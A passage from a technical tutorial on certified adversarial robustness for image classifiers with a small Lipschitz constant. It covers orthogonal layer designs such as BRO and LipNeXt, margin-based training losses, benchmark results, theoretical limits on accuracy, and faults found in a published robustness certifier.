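If V is a single column v, the BRO formula gives the reflection in the plane perpendicular to v, which reverses the component of the input along v and keeps the rest. With n independent columns, it reverses n directions. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V of full rank would reverse every direction and always give −I, so training could not change the layer. One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers performed about as well as or better than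 networks of SOC or LOT layers and needed less computation.

### Why sorting replaces ReLU

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never raises the bound, but it discards any part of a change that reaches an inactive unit. If half the units in a layer are inactive, a change in a random direction keeps about half its squared length, or 71% of its length. After ten such layers, about 1/32 of the length remains, and orthogonal matrices between the layers cannot restore it. The bound stays at 1, but the logits change much less than the bound allows, so the margins are smaller.

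A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are both 1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces the product to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

Brau and colleagues trace the usual remedy to Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who in 2019 proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides the units into groups and sorts the numbers in each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, replaces each pair with its larger member followed by its smaller one. With MaxMin, a network can compute the absolute value of an input x using two layers of norm 1. The first layer, which is orthogonal, produces x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, returns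 |x|.

Sorting rearranges numbers, so a small change to the input keeps its full length, except where two numbers in a group tie. Sorting also never moves two inputs further apart. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of norm-constrained layers with GroupSort can approximate every function with the permitted Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof concerns maximum-coordinate distance and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. They also cite a 2025 result by Murari and colleagues that residual networks with constant 1 can approximate every such function with ReLU. This fits the CPL example, where a shortcut and a ReLU together produced −|x|. Even so, Prach and colleagues got better results from CPL and SLL when they added MaxMin between the layers.

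### LipNeXt keeps the weights orthogonal during training

Formulas such as the Cayley transform have to run at every training step. LipNeXt, the network that Hu and colleagues scaled to one to two billion parameters, instead starts with orthogonal matrices and uses a modified optimiser that keeps them orthogonal at every update.

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights X, which usually changes some of their singular values. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that would do this. What remains has the form XA, where A is skew-symmetric, and the optimiser multiplies X by the matrix exponential of A:

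new X = X × exp(A), exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is always orthogonal, so multiplying an orthogonal weight matrix X by exp(A) gives another orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, and a training step turns X by a small angle.

Computing the exponential of A exactly would take too long, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of its power series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the A²/2 term. It adds one or two more terms for larger updates and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. An update adds at most five matrix multiplications.

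Leaving out the later terms means that a rotation by 0.03 radians lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. After 100,000 such steps, the norm would be about 1% too large. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. To steady training, it also regularly goes back several steps and repeats them at half size.

This optimiser handles only square matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Any kernel with two or more nonzero weights weakens or strengthens some pattern of stripes, as subtracting each pixel's neighbour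 did in the earlier example.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts, which have no weights to learn. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Split the channels into five groups. Shift four of them by one pixel, each in a different direction, and leave the fifth in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix, a bias and the activation.

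The shift keeps R and Rᵀ from cancelling, so every block combines each pixel with its neighbours, and information spreads further as the network gets deeper. The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it takes the absolute value of half the channels, it can reproduce MaxMin with an orthogonal matrix before and after it. The final pooling step, which also has Lipschitz constant 1, computes the Euclidean length of each channel's values over all positions.

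### Adding the required margin to the loss

A network with constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, so in 2018 Tsuzuku and colleagues included the certificate in the training loss. On an ordinary network, they found that the product of the layer bounds was about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near the images. The smallest change with which an attack succeeded was 1.82 times as large as the distance obtained by dividing the margin by the slope near an image. These are estimates, since neither the slopes nor the attacks came from exhaustive searches, but they suggest that most of the certificate's weakness came from multiplying the layer bounds. Removing the factor of 40, as they hoped to do, would bring the certified radii to within a factor of about two of the distances that the attack found.

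Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 × L × ε to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss, where ε is a chosen radius. The true class has the highest logit after this addition exactly when the network certifies the image at radius ε. The loss therefore rewards certified classification rather than just correct classification. When L is not fixed, the program computes it from the current weights at each step, so training can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by raising the margin.

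Suppose a two-class network with L = 1 gives a cat picture the logits 0.35 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". The margin is 0.1 and the certified radius is 0.07. With ε = 0.141, the method raises the "dog" logit by 0.2, to 0.45. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 47.5%, and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, is 0.744. Without the addition, the probability would be 52.5% and the loss 0.644.

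Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that when ε is very large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same output, because it has L = 0 and needs no margin.

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, expresses the same requirement with an extra class that means "not certified". This class's logit is the second-highest logit plus √2 × L × ε. For the cat picture, it would be 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, which is above the 0.35 for "cat", so the network abstains. If the logit for "cat" rose above 0.45, the network would answer "cat", and the answer would be certified at radius ε, provided that the program computes L correctly. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with the extra class included. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the wrong classes' logits separately for each image, so that the full requirement applies to the wrong classes whose logits are close to the correct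 class's.

Like a penalty on the product, training on the bound favours networks in which no layer undoes another's stretching, which should make the product tighter. Results from Lai and colleagues suggest that it does. They compared a network with ordinary convolutions, trained with a loss that includes the product of its blocks' constants, with networks of the same general design built from orthogonal or other 1-Lipschitz layers. The network with ordinary convolutions certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141, and the best of the others certified 78.3%. The network with ordinary convolutions classified 86.7% of the unaltered images correctly, so even an exact calculation of the distance to the boundary could have certified only another 8.6% of the images as correct and robust. The same product would have certified almost no images for a network trained in the ordinary way.

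### Temperature and annealing

The offset √2 × L × ε sets the margin that training aims for, but it hardly affects how much weight each image gets in training. When L is 1, the logits differ by so little that certified and uncertified images get almost equal weight. Later losses therefore divide the logits by a temperature t before softmax. Prach and Lampert's AOL paper used both the offset and the temperature.

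For two classes with margin m, the loss is

t × ln(1 + e^(−(m − offset)/t)).

The slope of the loss with respect to m measures how strongly a training step pushes the margin up. The table gives the absolute value of this slope for two images. A certificate at radius 0.141 requires a margin of about 0.2. One image has a margin of 0.1, which is too small, and the other has a margin of 0.8, four times what is required.

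| Loss | Slope at margin 0.1 | Slope at margin 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.475 | 0.310 | 1.5 |
| Offset 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.354 | 1.5 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.083 | 7.2 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.25, annealing with β = 1 | 0.578 | 0.0135 | 43 |

At a temperature of 0.25, the image that still needs a certificate gets about seven times as much weight in training as the other. A higher temperature keeps increasing the margins of images already certified at a radius of 0.141, which helps certify them at larger radii. Brau and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Prach and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.25 in their comparison of layers but doubled the offset, because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images.

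Some researchers had instead subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss, which rewards a larger margin on every correctly classified image without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot deliver this. Simple geometry supports them, since two correctly classified images of different classes at a distance of 0.5 cannot both have certified radii above 0.25. Their own loss, logit annealing, reduces the reward as an image becomes secure:

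loss = −t × (1 − p)^β × ln p,

where p is the true class's probability after the offset and temperature, and β sets how quickly the reward fades. The last row of the table shows the effect.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with annealing. The radii also varied more with the unlimited reward (variance 0.100) than with annealing (0.080), which suggests that training with the unlimited reward partly went into increasing the radii of images that were already secure.

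The loss can matter more than the type of layer. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues started from an existing network that certified 35.3% of test images at radius 0.141. The annealing loss raised this to 36.6%, a different pooling step to 37.1% and BRO layers to 37.6%.

Another approach trains networks to increase the margin while reducing a Lipschitz bound that is tighter than the product of the layer norms. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports that networks trained this way certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than much larger networks built from AOL or SLL layers.

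### Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best training method in the comparison by Huang and colleagues certified 54.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141. The table shows later results collected by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. The radii 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images. The generated images come from diffusion models.

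| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | no | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
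| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LiResNet is a residual network that uses the product of its blocks' Lipschitz constants in the loss, and BRONet combines BRO layers with logit annealing. LipNeXt is the newest system covered in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

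Among the networks trained without generated images, none is best at every radius. AOL, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.424, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 13 percentage points lower than that of the LipNeXt network in the table. Reporting certified accuracy only at radius 0.141 would hide this trade-off.

BRONet's improvement over the Cayley network of 2021 comes mostly from the loss, the data and the rest of the architecture, rather than from the type of layer. When Lai and colleagues used Cayley layers in their own architecture, with the same loss and generated images as BRONet, the network reached 77.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.141, compared with 78.3% for BRO layers.

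ImageNet is much harder because it has 1,000 classes, which leave less room for large margins.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 98 million | no | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

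LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies only 0.5 percentage points more images than BRONet with generated data, although it is more than twenty times as large. Its advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks. At that radius, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, while a LiResNet with 51 million parameters certified 14.2%.

In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-block LipNeXt network raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, and going to 128 raised it only to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.424 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute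 such losses to the small training set.

### More data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how certified accuracy depends on the number of training images. They trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the computation equal by making twice as many passes over a subset half the size. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141. More computation on the same data helped much less, with diminishing gains.

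A lack of capacity does not explain this. A fully connected network of AOL layers, trained with a large offset for 3,000 passes through the data, certified nearly all its training images even at a radius of 1, but far fewer test images. Such networks can separate training images by wide margins, though these margins don't carry over to new images.

Generated images can extend the training set, and *LipNeXt* and other papers rely on them for their best results. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) combined them with large orthogonal dense layers and raised the best certified accuracy by up to 8.5 points. But generated images seem to help less than real ones. LiResNet gained about 8 points at radius 0.141 from 4 million generated images. Adding these to the 50,000 originals doubled the data more than six times, which at 5 points per doubling would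 have given over 30 points. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated images faded if the network did not grow with the data.

The generated images may also bring in outside information. Prach and Lampert report that Hu, Leino and colleagues filtered theirs with a model trained on 940 million images, so results with and without such data are not directly comparable.

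Prach and Lampert explain the need for data with a constructed example. Each input has many coordinates that are 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two classes to each combination of them. One further coordinate is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other. A classifier that reads only this last coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but a tiny change can erase the coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and because the rule is arbitrary, each training example gives the class of only one combination. Twenty coordinates of 1 or −1 have about a million combinations. They prove that for any training set size, there are problems of this kind in which a perfectly robust classifier exists but every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack.

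CIFAR-10 has a similar division, although photographs are not arbitrary in this way. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The last 2,560 patterns together account for only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network given only these faint patterns still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 certified 9% at radius 0.141. The 16 strongest patterns account for 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only these classified just 43% of test images correctly. Much of what helps a classifier on new images is therefore too faint to give a large margin when the Lipschitz constant is 1.

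## What a small Lipschitz constant costs

Networks trained for certification classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 85.0% accuracy when trained without generated images, while an ordinary network in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reaches 93.8%. Either no network with a small Lipschitz constant can be as accurate as an ordinary one, or such networks exist and training fails to find them.

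### Functions that a limit on layer norms excludes

A ReLU network whose layer norms have a product of at most k cannot represent every function with a Lipschitz constant of k. Huster, Chiang and Chadha prove this for maximum-coordinate distance in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). They follow the network's output along a straight line through the input space and add up the sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. They prove that this total, which they call the intrinsic variability, is at most 2k.

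For |x|, the slope jumps from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and the slopes at the two ends add 1 each. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a total of 22, so it needs a product of at least 11. The slope of sin x keeps oscillating over the whole real line, so its total is infinite and no finite product is enough.

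Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean distance by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. This is false, since a single column with entries 1 and 1 has a largest row sum of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Their conclusion still holds for a network with one hidden layer that computes |x|. The products of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights must add up to 1 over the units that are on at the far right, and to −1 over those on at the far left. The absolute values of these products therefore add up to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two layers' norms is at least that sum.

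They also trained networks with 500 hidden units on MNIST while penalising the product. A moderate penalty increased the certified radii. A stronger one lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and eventually the radii stopped growing, even on the training images. They concluded that such networks underfit and that more expressive ones would do better.

For maximum-coordinate distance, the limit applies to any activation function that acts on each number separately, and it can be severe. Suppose all d coordinates of an input are 0 or 1, and an input belongs to the first class only if every coordinate is 1. Any two different inputs are at distance 1, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest example has a certified radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some datasets of this kind, no standard network with norm-one layers can certify more than 1/(2d), which is about 0.00016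 for 3,072 coordinates. In the case of a single linear layer, this is because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so at least one coordinate has a weight of at most 1/d, and flipping that coordinate changes the score by at most 1/d.

Sorting activations remove this limit, although Zhang and colleagues show that MaxMin networks need a depth proportional to d for some of these functions. For Euclidean distance, a residual design removes it even with ReLU. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove that networks of convex potential layers can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and b = 0, such a layer sorts a pair of numbers into descending order, as MaxMin does.

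The theorem allows any width and depth, and any norm for the first layer, provided that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of the layer norms could then be far above 1, and using it as the bound would certify much less than the network's true constant allows. Existing networks of this type limit the norm of the first layer to 1, and Murari and colleagues note that their proof does not cover such networks.

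Their second theorem concerns a new architecture with explicit limits on all its weights and a width of d + 3, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. In this architecture, d values carry a copy of the input through the network, and the other three hold running maxima and minima while the network builds the function from flat pieces, one at a time. The depth therefore grows with the number of pieces, and the theorem does not bound it.

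One output is enough for two classes. With ten classes, a designer could build a separate network for each, but the gap between two logits could then change at a rate of up to 2. The certified radius would be the margin divided by 2, instead of by √2 as for a single constrained network with ten outputs. Murari and colleagues leave constrained networks with several outputs to future work. Their theorems cover which functions the weights can express, but not whether training finds those weights.

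### Any boundary, but not any margin

Limiting the Lipschitz constant cannot by itself reduce accuracy. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite constant L. Dividing its logits by L gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same predictions.

They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any two-class classifier makes the same predictions as the sign of some function with Lipschitz constant 1. However intricate the decision boundary, the distance to it, counted as negative on one side, is such a function. If the two classes are at least some fixed distance apart, a network with norm-limited layers and sorting activations can classify every input correctly. They trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise.

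None of this guarantees useful certified radii, because the margins can be tiny. Requiring wider margins at a given constant can lower accuracy. Suppose six images lie along a line, with two cats at 0, a dog at 1, a cat at 2 and two dogs at 3. A single score with constant 1, positive for cats and negative for dogs, can zigzag between 0.5 and −0.5. It classifies all six images correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.5. The score 0.5 − x misclassifies the cat at 2 but gives the dogs at 3 a radius of 2.5. No classifier can label all six images correctly and also certify a dog at 3 beyond a distance of 1, because it would have to label everything within that larger radius "dog", including the cat at 2.

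Which of these solutions training produces depends on the loss. If we count the margin as negative for a wrong answer, the average margin is 0.5 for the zigzag and 0.83 for the straight line. Training that maximizes only the average margin therefore produces the straight line. Béthune and colleagues show that cross-entropy approaches this behaviour when the score is multiplied by a very small factor (a high temperature) before the loss. They prove that the resulting classifier can have an error arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the classes do not overlap. A large factor brings training closer to the highest possible accuracy on the training images.

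With a suitable setting, a small convolutional network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt reached only 85.0% without generated images, presumably because its training aims at certified radii. When Béthune and colleagues varied the settings of three loss functions, robust accuracy fell as accuracy on unaltered images rose.

### How far apart the classes are

In the six-image example, the trade-off begins when the required radius exceeds half the distance between two classes. Yang and colleagues measured the maximum-coordinate distance between classes in four image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a selection of ImageNet classes.

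| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The table excludes a few images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance in it is more than twice the attack radius. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images is 0.106, which would allow every colour value to move by 27 of its 255 steps.

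They then prove that separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" remains lowest.

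Huster and colleagues gave a similar construction in 2018. They also found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier could therefore be correct and robust on those images up to a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the standard radius of 0.141.

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier described data on which any accurate classifier must be fragile. Yang and colleagues reply that this example requires an attack radius at least as large as the distance between the class averages, much larger than the usual radii for these images.

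The theorem assumes that all possible images of different classes are separated, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs may exist and expect them to be rare. A larger difficulty is that the theorem's classifier requires every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it gives a new image the class of the nearest training image. Huster and colleagues warn that their own construction would probably do poorly on new images.

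### Why training falls short

Several training methods produce networks that are accurate and robust on the training images but much less so on new ones. The table shows results from Yang and colleagues for CIFAR-10, under an attack that may change each value by up to 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output around each training image. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

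| Training | Unaltered test images | Test images under attack | Training images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% |

Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and slightly raised both test figures. Yang and colleagues infer that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data itself.

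This differs from the underfitting that Huster and colleagues saw in 2018. Better layers have since removed much of that underfitting, and the AOL network certified nearly all its training images at radius 1. Generalisation is now the harder problem, and better training methods may not be enough to solve it. Prach and Lampert constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists but no method can learn it from the available data. CIFAR-10 may resemble these problems to some degree, so the separation between its classes does not show that 50,000 images are enough to learn a robust classifier.

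Béthune and colleagues prove that, if the Lipschitz constant is fixed, the training loss approaches the test loss as the training set grows. They also bound the VC dimension of classifiers that abstain when the margin is below a chosen size. The VC dimension measures how many examples a family of classifiers may need. Halving that minimum margin multiplies their bounds by 2ⁿ for inputs with n coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the bounds give no practical assurance about a real training set.

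### Fitting noise smoothly takes more parameters

A small constant may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input numbers each. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p).

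Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε is the amount by which the mean squared training error is below σ². The theorem has four main conditions:

- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, so σ is above zero.
- The network fits part of that noise, so ε is above zero.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of a limited number of such groups.
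- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them has a limited effect on the output.

The proof uses a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a fixed function with constant L takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can form roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

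A network can fit n examples with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Keeping the constant from growing with d takes about nd parameters, or 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a network with D layers and p parameters, the lower bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)), but most of this dependence on depth disappears if the product of the layer norms stays moderate.

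Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with LipNeXt's two billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative because it depends on guesses about the noise and the effective dimension of the images. The law also concerns the fit to training data, not accuracy on new images, and it does not apply to a network whose training stops before the network fits the noise.

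The law of robustness depends heavily on the isoperimetry condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for other kinds of data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later research extended the law to common classification losses, and a lower bound of order n^(1/d) holds for bounded inputs in general. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound restricts very little.

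### What a Euclidean radius covers

When n numbers change, the Euclidean length of the change is at least the largest single change and at most √n times that change. A Euclidean radius of r therefore allows k values to change by r/√k each at the same time. The table applies this to the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, or 0.141.

| Colour values that change equally | Limit for each, in steps of 1/255 |
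|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 3 (one pixel) | 20.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 (one colour throughout the image) | 1.1 |
| 3,072 (the whole image) | 0.65 |

An ordinary image file stores values in whole steps, so any value that changes must move by at least one step. The guarantee covers one-step changes to at most 1,295 values, which is fewer than the image contains. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if they all change equally, even a radius of 1 allows each to move by only 0.66 of a step.

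Converting in the other direction also loses a lot. A guarantee for changes of up to 8/255 in every value covers some changes of Euclidean length 1.74, but it guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.031. The smallest CIFAR-10 distance that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.212, shows only that the Euclidean distance is at least 0.212, while a radius of 0.141 for every image would require 0.282. Euclidean measurements by Huster and colleagues show that 95% of the images meet this requirement.

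Certified and attack-tested accuracy are comparable only at the same radius and with the same distance measure. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.141, while TRADES with dropout classifies 52.3% correctly under an attack that may change every value in the image by up to 0.031. That attack can make changes about twelve times as long in Euclidean distance, so these figures do not show that LipNeXt is harder to fool. LipNeXt's training also included generated images. The figures for Huang and colleagues' network, 54.3% certified and 64.8% under attack, are comparable because both use a Euclidean radius of 0.141.

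### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training leaves the layers unrestricted and can target any distance for which an attack is available. It gives no guarantee because, as Brau and colleagues explain, the attack used in training may miss the worst change. Training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the worst loss near each training image.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on them. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of votes for a class cannot change abruptly. If the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate, the vote share has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s, however steep the original classifier is.

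For example, suppose that s is 0.25 and "cat" gets 90% of the votes. The vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.6, so it stays above 50% within a distance of 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. More noise lowers the constant but makes the images harder to classify, so smoothing also trades accuracy for a larger guaranteed radius.

The exact vote share is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample. Zhang and colleagues give 100,000 noisy copies per image as typical. Raising the probability that the guarantee holds requires more copies. For maximum-coordinate distance, smoothing cannot give useful guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d, the same factor by which a Euclidean radius shrinks when all d input values may change.

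## When the computed guarantee is wrong

The guarantee is a theorem about real numbers, but a program computes the certified radius. The program may underestimate a norm, or compute the norm of a slightly different layer from the one in use. The program and the network also round their numbers, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Any of these errors can make the certified radius too large.

### Norms that come out too small

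Power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, so a program that stops it early divides the margin by too small a number. Suppose it underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 2%. The computed product is then 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 times the true product, which makes the computed radius about 1.22 times the correct one. If the program reports a radius of 0.141, the theorem guarantees only 0.115. With 50 such layers, the computed radius would be about 2.7 times the correct one.

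A radius inflated in this way can still happen to be valid. In an ordinary network, the product of the layer norms may be a thousand times larger than the true Lipschitz constant, which more than offsets an error of 22%. Networks built from orthogonal layers have much less slack, so underestimating the norms is most dangerous in these networks, whose certificates are the most useful.

### Norms of the wrong layer

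Calculating a layer's norm correctly but for the wrong stride or padding also invalidates the product. With a stride of 2, a 2×2 kernel of ones uses each pixel once and has norm 2. With a stride of 1 and circular padding, each pixel contributes to four outputs and the norm is 4. A program that assumes a stride of 2 when the network uses 1 therefore doubles the certified radius.

Padding usually matters less, but it can also make the computed norm too small. For example, a kernel that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour has norm √3, or about 1.73, on a row of three pixels with circular padding. With zero padding, the same kernel turns (1, −2, 2) into (3, −4, 2), which is 1.795 times as long, so the circular value is not an upper bound for the zero-padded layer.

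A convolutional layer accepts images of any size, but its norm can depend on that size. With zero padding, the 3×3 kernel of ones has norm 8.29 on an 8 by 8 image and 8.95 on a 32 by 32 image. A norm computed on small images can therefore be too low for larger ones.

### Faults in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the program that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo. They found two programming errors, which they reported to the developers, and a third fault caused by rounding.

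The first error made the program underestimate the norms of layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this by training an ordinary MNIST network, with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, and rescaling two of its layers in opposite directions. The rescaling left the network's true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. But the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682. At most 1,318 images, or about 13%, could have been both correctly classified and robust at that radius.

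The second error affected inputs whose logits are all equal. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero, but the program certified it at any radius. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows the weights can find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

The rounding fault occurred in networks with extremely small weights. The program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, which implies that no change to the input could alter the class.

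These faults matter most when a user downloads a network from someone with a reason to exaggerate its robustness. The program's results were almost right on networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally with GloRo. They consider the program good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for critical uses.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at some radius, every input within that distance of the original input gets the same class.

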